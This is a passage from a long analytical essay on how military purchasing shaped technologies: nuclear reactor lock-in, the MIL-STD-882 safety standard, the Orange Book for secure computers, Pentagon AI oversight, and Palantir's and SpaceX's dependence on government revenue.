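| Earlier purchases of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer takes A because 10 is more than 4. That purchase improves A and leaves B at 4, so every later buyer also takes A. Although each buyer chose the better option available at the time, A's payoff after 90 purchases is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 if the same buyers had chosen it.

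A government could rescue B with subsidies, but the longer it waits, the more this costs. Suppose payoffs rise evenly between the columns. At the start, the subsidy has to be 6 for the first buyer and can shrink to nothing after 20 buyers, for a total of 63. After 90 purchases of A, it has to start at 15 and continue for 50 buyers, for a total of about 383. Arthur concluded that small subsidies don't help a technology once its rival has shut it out.

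The same can happen to a single customer, even in a market with many alternatives, and is called vendor lock-in. Suppose an agency pays one company $20 million a year for a software system, and a rival offers an equally good one for $15 million. Moving the data and retraining the staff would cost $40 million. Switching would save only $25 million over five years, so the agency stays, and its supplier could raise the annual price by up to $3 million before leaving made sense. In civilian nuclear power, a whole industry settled on one kind of reactor.

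### Why the Navy chose ordinary water

A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. A heavy-water reactor uses water whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. A gas-graphite reactor uses graphite as the moderator and a gas as the coolant.

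After the Second World War the Navy wanted submarines that didn't have to surface to take in air for their engines. According to Cowan, the Navy worked on nuclear power alongside two kinds of diesel submarine, one that reused its exhaust gas with stored oxygen and one that took in air through a snorkel. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the nuclear program, settled on a light water reactor before some of the design studies were complete. Congress authorized the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, in 1951, and the Navy launched it in January 1954.

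Light water suited a submarine partly because it also shielded the crew from radiation (Rofer, 2015, *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*). The Navy gave its second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but replaced it with a light-water one after a few years. *“New” Nuclear Reactors, Same Old Story* quotes Rickover's reasons: the sodium plant was "expensive to build, complex to operate" and hard to repair. These criteria make sense for a warship, whose crew has to fix breakdowns at sea. The Navy cared much less about the price of electricity and the safety of a nearby city than a power company would.

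### From the submarine to the power station

The Soviet atomic test of 1949, which had led the Air Force to pay for SAGE, also made the United States eager to show quickly that it led in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. President Eisenhower made this a public goal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. Rickover's team had already designed a water-cooled reactor for an aircraft carrier, and adapting it was the fastest way to build a civilian plant. Rickover preferred to build the carrier reactor, but he proposed the civilian plant as a fallback that would keep the work going if the government shelved the carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear research, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Construction began in 1954 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the plant was running in less than four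 years.

Cost estimates gave no strong reason to prefer the Navy's design. Cowan cites a 1954 summary of several studies that estimated the cost of electricity from different reactors. The estimates, in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, were 6.4 for a boiling-water reactor (a light-water reactor whose water boils in the core), 6.5 for a fast breeder (which produces more fuel than it uses), 6.8 for a pressurized-water reactor like the Navy's, and 10.3 for a reactor with sodium and graphite. The engineer who compiled the figures warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

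By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, and Westinghouse and General Electric (GE) had completed or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. In 1963 GE sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed "turnkey" price, which meant that GE would pay for any overruns. It promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the AEC's estimate of the previous year, and Westinghouse soon made similar offers. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the Department of Energy, found that the two companies lost heavily on 14 turnkey plants. Utilities nevertheless ordered 44 more plants, without fixed prices, in the year and a half after the offers ended.

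Europe and the United States reinforced each other's choice of light water. France had its own gas-graphite design, but American subsidies to European buyers covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. When European countries dropped their own designs and chose light water, American utilities took it as a sign that light water was good, and their orders in turn encouraged the Europeans.

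Naval work gave Westinghouse a reactor design and the experience to build it, which were enough to determine the direction of its civilian business. The Navy's influence did not depend on its suppliers needing the money. Charles Weaver, a Westinghouse vice president, told Congress in the 1950s that the company could not risk its financial stability for "a relatively small project" such as a civilian reactor.

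### Whether the losing designs were safer

Reactor engineers of the time considered loss of coolant the worst plausible accident. If a pipe breaks in a light-water reactor and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops without the water to moderate it. But the fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat, which can melt the core.

Cowan argued that gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors had advantages here. Their lower power density (the heat produced per cubic meter of core) means that temperatures rise more slowly after a loss of coolant, giving operators more time to act. He also pointed to redundancy in the pressure system. In Canada's heavy-water reactors, for example, the coolant runs through many separate pressure tubes instead of one large vessel, so a single failure need not empty the whole core.

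He did not claim to have proved that light water was inferior. He defined the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one to survive, which nobody can observe for designs that never received the same development. His comparison of operating records up to 1987 favored heavy water but did not adjust for differences in regulation between countries. Light water did much better when he averaged by country, largely because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still ranked behind heavy water.

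Others dispute that the abandoned designs were safer. A commentary in Energy Intelligence, a trade publication, argues that today's "advanced" reactors, some of which are reworked versions of early designs, are not necessarily safer or cheaper. The evidence against sodium is strong. Rofer lists partial meltdowns in two American sodium-cooled reactors, in 1955 and 1966. *“New” Nuclear Reactors, Same Old Story* covers 22 sodium-cooled fast reactors whose histories are mostly known, and more than half of them had sodium leaks. Rickover was probably right to remove sodium from the Seawolf. But sodium's problems don't tell us much about gas-graphite and heavy water, the designs Cowan thought had lost unfairly. Graphite has a mixed record too. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used it as a moderator, though with water as the coolant.

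### Whether light water won on merit

The simplest alternative explanation, from Gillespie and colleagues, is that light water did best in the AEC's tests. From 1955 the agency ran a program in which utilities built demonstration plants of several types. A sodium-cooled breeder near Detroit never entered commercial operation. After rival designs failed in the second round, the AEC concentrated on light water, and no other type succeeded in the American market.

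The timing weakens this explanation. Utilities began ordering full-scale light-water plants in 1963, the year the program completed its only heavy-water plant and four years before it completed its gas-cooled one. By the time the first full-scale commercial light-water plants were running, utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity based on expectations. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year had a capacity of 926 megawatts. The tests also compared designs that had received very different amounts of development, since the Navy's prototype had been running since 1953. In Arthur's model, a technology's quality depends partly on how many people have already bought it, so a late test cannot show whether a design performed well because it was inherently better or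 because it had been used more.

The Navy was only partly responsible for the use of light-water reactors in civilian nuclear power. The pressurized-water reactor was developed from the submarine reactor, but the boiling-water reactor that GE sold came from AEC experiments in Idaho, so light-water reactors would have had one well-funded sponsor even without the Navy.

Public money also mattered, though not all of it favored light water. In 1957 Congress capped reactor owners' liability for nuclear accidents, after GE and Westinghouse had testified that they would not sell commercial reactors without protection. By the lowest estimate Gillespie and colleagues use, the cap was worth about $14 billion through 2005, more than the $12.7 billion the AEC spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972 (both in 2010 dollars). The cap made any kind of reactor easier to sell, so it helps explain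 why utilities bought nuclear plants, but not why they chose light water.

Costs are harder to reconcile with the lock-in story, which depends on experience making a technology better. One study that Cowan cites found that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second cut it by another 4 percent. Over the longer run, however, American plants became more expensive, and those completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones. Gillespie and colleagues attribute this to construction delays, but could not determine how much of the delay came from new safety rules, larger and more complex designs, or inexperienced utilities, about half of which bought only one reactor. Rival designs would have run into many of the same problems. Rising costs made nuclear power less attractive compared with coal, but did not necessarily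 help heavy-water reactors catch up with light-water ones.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object to the theory itself. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, but count the result as a market failure only if someone knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative was better. Otherwise, people made the best choice they could and later regretted it. They also doubt that buyers are as passive as Arthur assumes. The owner of a better technology can sell it at a loss to the first customers and recover the money later.

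GE and Westinghouse sold reactors at a loss to win early customers, but these were light-water reactors, the technology they had already built. The 1954 estimates were too uncertain to identify the best design, so the choice of light water looks more like one to regret in hindsight than an error that could have been avoided at the time. But the AEC had asked for more research before Shippingport, and that research was feasible. If the haste was a mistake, it was the government's, made for Cold War prestige.

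### What the Navy's success did to safety research

Rofer, a chemist who worked in the reactor division at Los Alamos until the AEC closed it, describes a less direct effect. Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover's who had led the Shippingport team, became head of the AEC's reactor development in 1964. From about 1968 he put all of his division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder, using the Navy's method of pursuing one goal under a strict chain of command. Albert Crewe, the director of Argonne National Laboratory, objected that the laboratory's purpose was "not to build submarines but to produce knowledge."

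Shippingport and the Navy's ships had operated for a decade without serious problems, which made it easy to believe that engineers had mastered reactor safety. The AEC cut back and later ended safety research at the national laboratories, including work on loss-of-coolant accidents. The laboratories' work on alternative designs ended too, which left light-water reactors with even less competition. The meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 both followed a loss of coolant. Rofer thinks that continued research might have produced modifications in time to prevent them. Nobody can verify that, and she lost her own division in the reorganization. She blames Shaw and the AEC, not any demand from the Navy. Still, the good record of small reactors at sea was one reason for doing less research on possible failures of much larger reactors near cities.

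### When a military choice lasts

In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Light-water reactors have now led for more than half a century, and new projects still move toward them. The magazine reports that the developers of Nuward, a small French pressurized-water reactor, chose to redesign it around proven components after talking to customers. One start-up stopped developing its own reactor so that it could offer fuel reprocessing to owners of light-water plants. Reviving an abandoned design is slow, partly because regulations and technology have changed too much for engineers to rely on data from the 1960s, as Rofer notes.

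The case suggests that a military buyer's preferred design can outlast its purchases when civilian customers have different needs but arrive before anyone has developed alternatives. Power companies needed cheap electricity and plants that were safe near cities, but they got a design that the Navy had picked for submarines. Microchips posed less of a problem because offices also wanted small, reliable circuits. The properties most at risk are therefore those that the first buyer has little reason to care about, even if it is strict about safety in its own use.

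Developing several designs at once makes this less likely. *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies* (DeLeon, 1976) found that the most successful countries had typically developed more than one type of reactor. *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (Allen, 1976) drew the same lesson from the early American program, in which the failure of one reactor did not stop the others. Timing also matters in Arthur's model. In the example above, backing the neglected technology after 90 purchases cost six times as much as it would have at the start.

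## Military standards for safe systems and secure computers

Military buyers have sometimes asked for more safety than civilian customers would pay for. The Pentagon did so twice during the Cold War, publishing a standard for its weapons and later one for the computers that held its secrets. Contractors still follow the weapons standard, while the computer standard lasted about fifteen years.

### Missiles that exploded in their silos

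Aircraft designers traditionally built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again. *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, calls this "fly-fix-fly" and notes that it worked best with low, slow aircraft. The method did not suit nuclear missiles because they had to be safe the first time.

The Air Force learned the need for system safety from the Atlas F, a liquid-fueled missile kept in underground silos. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), four of the 71 missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error, which could not explain the loss of missiles without pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to faults in design, operations and management. Many of the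 problems were at the interfaces between parts of the system, and nobody had noticed them in time.

In 1963 the Air Force published a specification that made contractors look for hazards while they were still designing a system. Its Minuteman missile program was one of the first to work this way. The whole Pentagon adopted the specification in 1966, and in July 1969 it became MIL-STD-882, a 24-page military standard. The method has stayed much the same through later versions. In outline, and with a liquid-fueled missile as the example, a contractor working to the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) would do the following:

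1. List the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. Liquid oxygen leaking into a closed silo is one.
2. Work out how each hazard could arise, first within each subsystem, then where subsystems meet, then in the work of the crews who operate and maintain the missile.
3. Rate each hazard for severity, from I (catastrophic, such as a death or the loss of the system) to IV (negligible), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable).
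4. Combine the ratings. In the standard's sample table, a catastrophic accident that might happen occasionally (I-C) is unacceptable. If the chance is remote (I-D), the buyer has to decide, and if it is improbable (I-E), the buyer may accept it after a review.
5. Reduce the risk, trying remedies in a fixed order. The best is to design the hazard out, for example by using solid fuel, as Minuteman did. Next come safety devices such as automatic vents, then warnings such as a gas alarm. Written procedures and training are the last resort.
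6. Check that the remedy works, record it, and ask the buyer to accept whatever risk remains.

The order in step 5 reflects a view of accidents that engineers still hold. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper from MIT, argues that removing a hazard or simplifying the system usually works better than adding backup parts. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) explains that system safety has a different aim from reliability engineering, which tries to stop parts from failing. An accident can happen even when every part works as its designer intended.

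MIL-STD-882 lets the military office running a weapons program decide how safe the weapon must be. The 1984 version, quoted in *Systems safety including DOD standards*, called for reducing risk "to a level acceptable to the managing activity", meaning that office. An office in a hurry can accept more risk, but it must do so knowingly and on the record. The Pentagon could impose the method because it was the only customer for a nuclear missile and paid for the extra engineering, but it had far less power over computer makers.

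### Secrets on a shared computer

In the 1960s, engineers developed time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Much of the early interest came from MIT's work on SAGE. Time-sharing created a problem for the military, because a person cleared for Secret documents might share a machine with Top Secret files. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe a 1972 Air Force panel that found no existing system safe for such use. Government teams sent to break into these systems had always succeeded. The panel estimated that the lack of safe systems caused inefficiency costing $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research program.

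MITRE researchers David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the program's mathematical definition of security. Each user and file has a security level L, from unclassified up to Top Secret. A user may read a file only if L(user) ≥ L(file). A program that is reading file 1 may write to file 2 only if L(file 2) ≥ L(file 1). The second rule defeats a "Trojan horse", a program that does its advertised job while secretly copying a Top Secret file into an unclassified one. These controls are mandatory, so users can't waive them even for their own files.

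Programs can still leak secrets without breaking these rules. On a computer that won't let a program change a file while another program is reading it, a Top Secret program can signal a 1 by opening an unclassified file and a 0 by leaving it closed. An uncleared program can read the signal by trying to change the file. At ten signals a second, a 20-character password (160 bits) would leak in 16 seconds. Researchers called these leaks covert channels and concluded that they could slow the leaks but not remove them all.

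At first the Pentagon planned to pay contractors to build secure systems to its own specifications. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a defense official, changed the plan so that computer companies would build security into their ordinary products and the government would grade the results. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications, set up an evaluation center in 1981. The center published its criteria in August 1983, and the final version is dated December 26, 1985 (NIST 1985). Readers called the criteria the Orange Book, after the color of the cover.

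The grades ran from D to A1, and each one added requirements to the one below it. The counts in the table come from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). They include repeat evaluations of new versions, so the number of different products is smaller.

| Grade | What a product needed | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the grade for minimal or no protection | – |
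| C1 | Logins, and users who can decide who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Records of what each user did, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels on users and files, with mandatory rules | 28 |
| B2 | A formal written model of the security rules, and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A protective core small enough to analyze fully, and a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | 5 |
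| A1 | A mathematical proof, using approved software, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

An A1 proof covered a product's specification, a precise description of what the program should do, but did not show that the program followed it. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built software for checking proofs, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a security researcher at SRI International, defended the practice, arguing that proving the code was pointless if the design was wrong and that the product would have changed by the time anyone finished the proof.

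The amount of work needed to prove code correct supports Neumann's argument. On one early project, trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines a day. At that rate, one person would have needed between 7 and 20 years of working days to verify the 10,000-line core of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 product. The core of a system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was developing had almost 50,000 statements and would have taken one person 33 to 100 years. Fewer than 200 people had the skills to do this work.

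### Why companies stopped at C2 and B1

The center's staff thought of B1 as "training wheels". They expected companies to start at C2 or B1 and move up as customers came to want more security. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above, and over the life of the scheme only 15 of the 76 evaluations did.

The evaluation process was part of the trouble. An early draft had named products as examples of each grade, but the final version left them out, and companies found that evaluators read the text differently than they did. IBM expected a C2 for RACF, a product that controlled access to files on its mainframes, because the draft had listed it at that grade, but it got a C1 in 1984. Lipner reports that discussion at the time centered on RACF's failure to guarantee that a new file held nothing from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow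 the machine too much, although a competing product included it and earned a C2. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the Orange Book did not clearly require for the lower grades, so companies hired people to write documents that their programmers never used.

Evaluation for A1, the highest security rating, could take so long that a product's technology was outdated before it finished. The System Development Corporation, which had written SAGE's software, began work on a network security system called Blacker in 1984 and received an A1 rating for it in 1991, after five years of evaluation. DEC conceived a system intended for A1 in 1981 and began full outside trials in late 1989. By then the computer it was designed for was old and slow, and customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. DEC cancelled the project in 1990.

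Lipner was the manager who cancelled it, and he had reviewed the Orange Book before its release, so his history also defends his own decision. But MacKenzie and Pottinger, who interviewed people involved, found the same lack of buyers elsewhere. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to the market it could reach with a B3 rating, so Honeywell dropped the proofs.

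Government offices were themselves reluctant to buy secure systems. One participant recalled that they would ask for strong security when inviting bids, and then the requirements "would be waived, watered down." They could usually buy a newer, cheaper and less secure machine instead. Lost sales raised the price of each secure system, which drove away more buyers. American export controls made it hard to sell systems with the top security grades even to close allies.

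Few civilian customers wanted computers built to the Orange Book's higher ratings. Banks cared about security, but they mainly wanted to prevent unauthorized changes to records, whereas the Orange Book concentrated on keeping information secret. Banks also had no system of clearances, so they had little use for the data labels that a B rating required and a C rating did not. Offices had been able to use nearly the same microchips as missiles, but military orders for secure computers paid for features that banks would not use.

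Even some military users found the mandatory rules hard to work with. Lipner describes a Navy experiment with secure email in which a system built on Bell and LaPadula's model was almost unusable.

In 1987 the government set a lower goal. A new policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Companies did submit their standard operating systems, and soon an agency would have had difficulty buying one without a C2 evaluation. But most evaluations were late, with 46 of the 76 coming after 1992. A rating could also mean less than it seemed to. In 1996 the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

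European governments meanwhile wrote their own criteria. They objected that the Orange Book tied the number of security features to the strength of the evidence that they worked, which left no room for a simple device with very strong evidence. Their approach largely prevailed in the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book in 1999. At first it required the same heavy documentation. When independent researchers started publishing flaws in commercial software, evaluated products proved no harder to attack than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

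Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. He grants that C2 features such as access controls and audit records are now common, but doubts that anyone can show the Orange Book was the reason. Its failure is weak evidence against security standards in general, since agencies could still buy other products and regularly did.

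### What the Pentagon asks of AI

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted ethical principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that a system has defined uses and has been tested for them, and "governable" means that people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A 2022 plan turned the principles into 64 lines of effort under the name Responsible AI, but it has no pass-or-fail grades like those in the Orange Book.

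The requirements for weapons are firmer. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive requires thorough checks of hardware and software and realistic tests, including tests against an adaptive adversary. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

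A language model that summarizes intelligence or drafts a plan is usually not a weapon under the directive, even if its output influences what a commander attacks. The main safeguard for these uses is the person who reads the output. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions with military leaders and authorized personnel. MIL-STD-882 ranks relying on people to catch a machine's errors among the weakest remedies.

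The department has also changed what it means by Responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on October 14, 2026, reports that under the defense secretary's January 2026 strategy, the term means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy therefore targets companies' use restrictions, over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, rather than whether a model has passed a test. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI division still aims to build trust through testing and monitoring, while also removing policy barriers.

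The division has few people to do it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorized posts, while the department counted 378 uses of AI. The ratio of staff to uses overstates the shortage because the armed services do most of the work of applying the principles, but they rely on a council to share methods and settle problems. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the GAO review, says that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and fix the staffing.

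### Cuts at the independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, the year the Orange Book came out. According to CBS News, lawmakers were concerned that the Pentagon had no independent view of how its weapons performed in real conditions. The office oversees operational tests of weapons and reports on them, and it does not answer to the program managers who want the weapons approved.

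In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he called some of its work "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory" and said that it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting number as 126 authorized posts, so the cut to 30 was either two-thirds or three-quarters. The office also lost its contractor support. The Pentagon projected savings of $300 million.

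The cuts affected the office's work on software and networks less than most of its other subjects. Its cyber assessment program had nine posts in January 2026, down from ten before the cuts, while land warfare went from 19 to five. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors besides staffing. GAO found that the cuts had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked the expertise for it. Troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

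Outsiders can now see less of the results. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation in August 2026 after the office removed all its public reports from its website.

Hegseth could order the office to drop work that no statute required, but only Congress could abolish it, because it was created by law. Much of the testing that matters for AI is not required by statute. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs explicit rules to keep the office involved in programs outside the "major" category, which covers the largest weapons purchases. A prototype agreement with an AI company for up to $200 million is well below the size of a major program.

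### Khlaaf's criticism of commercial models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised this problem in 2025, after the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these agreements allowed. From public information and published evaluations, she thought the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual defense thresholds for critical military work. She also considered commercial models a greater security risk than models built for the military, because the company, or an adversary who tampered with the model, could steer its answers. She cited xAI's Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after a change to its instructions.

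Khlaaf accepted that some experimental and research contracts might not need such assessments. The agreements were for prototypes, and the Pentagon could reasonably say that testing begins with a prototype. But Khlaaf noted that the announcement described using AI for "critical national security challenges". Whether the prototypes need assessments therefore depends on how soldiers and analysts use them. If they already rely on a model in operations, calling it a prototype does not justify skipping the tests.

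The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, defends speed in general terms, describing its approach as rapidly adopting private-sector AI and "taking calculated risks". In MIL-STD-882's terms, a risk is calculated once someone has listed the hazards, rated them and signed to accept the remaining risk. A general commitment to speed is not evidence that anyone has taken these steps for a particular model.

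Khlaaf's verdict is out of date because developers have since replaced the models she judged. Her complaint about the process is still valid, and it is harder to resolve now that AI companies release new models every few months. Neumann's objection to proving code applies here too, because an evaluation as long as Blacker's would cover a model that nobody used any more. The Pentagon would have to test each new version as it arrived, which takes a permanent staff of specialists.

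## Palantir and SpaceX, which sell heavily to the government

Palantir and SpaceX get a far larger share of their revenue from the US government than OpenAI does, so they better illustrate dependence on government sales in AI. Palantir sells software that combines an organization's scattered data so that its staff, and increasingly AI models, can act on it. SpaceX launches rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. It became an AI company in February 2026, when it bought xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok (Fortune, 2026).

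### Lockheed Martin at the far end of the scale

Both companies depend much less on government sales than a traditional defense contractor does. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, reports in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to investors, that 72 percent of its 2025 sales were to the US government and 63 percent to the Pentagon alone. Much of the rest went to allied governments. The F-35 accounted for 27 percent of sales.

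Lockheed often starts work before it and the government have agreed on terms and price. If they can't agree, the government can set the terms itself, as it has done before. In return, Lockheed has some protection: when the government cancels a contract for its own convenience, it generally pays Lockheed's costs so far, plus a profit on them. Lockheed has little room to walk away because its fighters have no commercial buyers.

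### Palantir's government share

In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's sales to American businesses passed its sales to the US government for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*), but the government's share of its revenue was the same as a year before. The table adds figures for earlier years from Benzinga (2025) and from Stocktwits' *Palantir Stock On Track To Open At Record High*. The last row subtracts all US government revenue from net income, assuming that costs and taxes stay the same.

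| Third quarter of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue ($ million) | 726 | 1,180 | 2,310 |
| US government | 320 (44%) | 486 (41%) | 953 (41%) |
| US businesses | 179 (25%) | 397 (34%) | 984 (43%) |
| Customers abroad | 227 (31%) | 297 (25%) | 373 (16%) |
| Net income ($ million) | 144 | 476 | 1,130 |
| Net income without US government sales ($ million) | −176 | −10 | 177 |

American businesses' share of Palantir's revenue rose, mostly because foreign customers' share fell. Government revenue nearly doubled in a year, growing as fast as the company's total revenue. At the early chipmakers, by contrast, sales to other customers grew much faster than sales to the government.

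Palantir nevertheless depends less on the government than it did in 2024. Losing every federal contract would have caused a large loss that year, but in 2026 the company would still have made money, even without cutting staff. It had $10.4 billion in cash and US Treasury securities at the end of September.

Some of its commercial sales depend on federal money, so this calculation is a little generous. In 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the customers that Palantir's executives quoted included L3Harris, a defense contractor, and OptumServe, which provides health services to federal agencies. The government figure also covers more than defense. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, software that tracks people who leave the country on their own. The Pentagon's share of Palantir's revenue is therefore below 41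 percent.

Palantir has spent little of this money on compute. It mostly adapts models trained by other companies, such as Nvidia's open models, to a customer's data. Its growth comes from software and the staff who install it, so the prediction that defense revenue would lead to data centers does not hold for Palantir.

### The Army agreement and Maven

In the summer of 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir, which lets any Army office buy the company's software on one set of terms. The agreement allows up to $10 billion in spending over as many as ten years, although SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it simply as a $10 billion contract. If the Army spent the full amount evenly over ten years, Palantir would receive $1 billion a year, about a quarter of what it now earns from the US government. The agreement replaced 75 separate contracts, and the Army expected to save money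 through volume discounts and by no longer paying resellers.

Palantir's best-known military product is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone video. Google left after protests by its employees, and Palantir has been a main supplier since 2019. The Pentagon gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the system in 2024 and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025.

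Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition models mark what may be a tank or a launcher. An analyst checks the mark and can nominate the object as a target. The software then lists the aircraft or guns in range and passes the choice to a commander for approval. Staff officers used to do this work in separate programs, copying coordinates from one to the next.

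To replace such a system, a new supplier would have to reconnect every data source, many of them secret, and get security approval for each network. Officers would have to learn new procedures, perhaps during a war, and units that share targets would have to switch together. Switching becomes harder with every new data source and every new class of trained officers, whether or not a better product exists.

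The AI model inside Palantir's software is much easier to replace than the software itself. On the November 2026 earnings call, Palantir's chief revenue officer said that in less than 48 hours L3Harris had tuned an open model on its own data and beaten the leading commercial model it was using, cutting costs by 95 percent in preliminary results. He also quoted Nvidia as saying it could not have started a similar project until it had "built the workflows in Palantir." These are sales pitches from a company that wants customers to see models as interchangeable, but they describe a real difference in bargaining power. Palantir could keep a customer for years, while the customer can replace the model in its software within days.

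Palantir's history shows that a customer can replace an entrenched system. The Army spent years building its own software for intelligence analysts, and in 2016 it was preparing to order more of it without considering products already on the market. Palantir sued, and a federal judge ruled that the law required the Army to consider them. Palantir won the contract in 2019. A newcomer would now have to displace Palantir, which had the advantage of competing against software that many soldiers disliked.

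### What pays for SpaceX's data centers

SpaceX published its accounts for the first time in May 2026, in the prospectus for its June stock offering. The US government provided 25.2 percent of its revenue in 2023, 24.2 percent in 2024 and 20.9 percent in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). The 2025 share was about $3.9 billion of $18.7 billion. No other customer provided more than 10 percent of revenue.

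The government's share of SpaceX's revenue covers civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, since SpaceX also flies cargo and astronauts for NASA. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that total revenue includes xAI and the social network X, and that the government's share would probably be higher without them. The AI business took in $813 million in the third quarter of 2025. If it took in that much every quarter, with almost none of it from the government, the government's share of the rest of SpaceX's revenue would be about 25 percent.

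Unlike Palantir, SpaceX is building compute on a very large scale. Its prospectus gives the figures through March 2026, and those for the third quarter come from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| Capital spending ($ billion) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
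|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SpaceX | 4.4 | 11.2 | 20.7 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| AI | 0.5 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 16.4 |
| AI as share of total | 10% | 50% | 61% | 76% | 84% |

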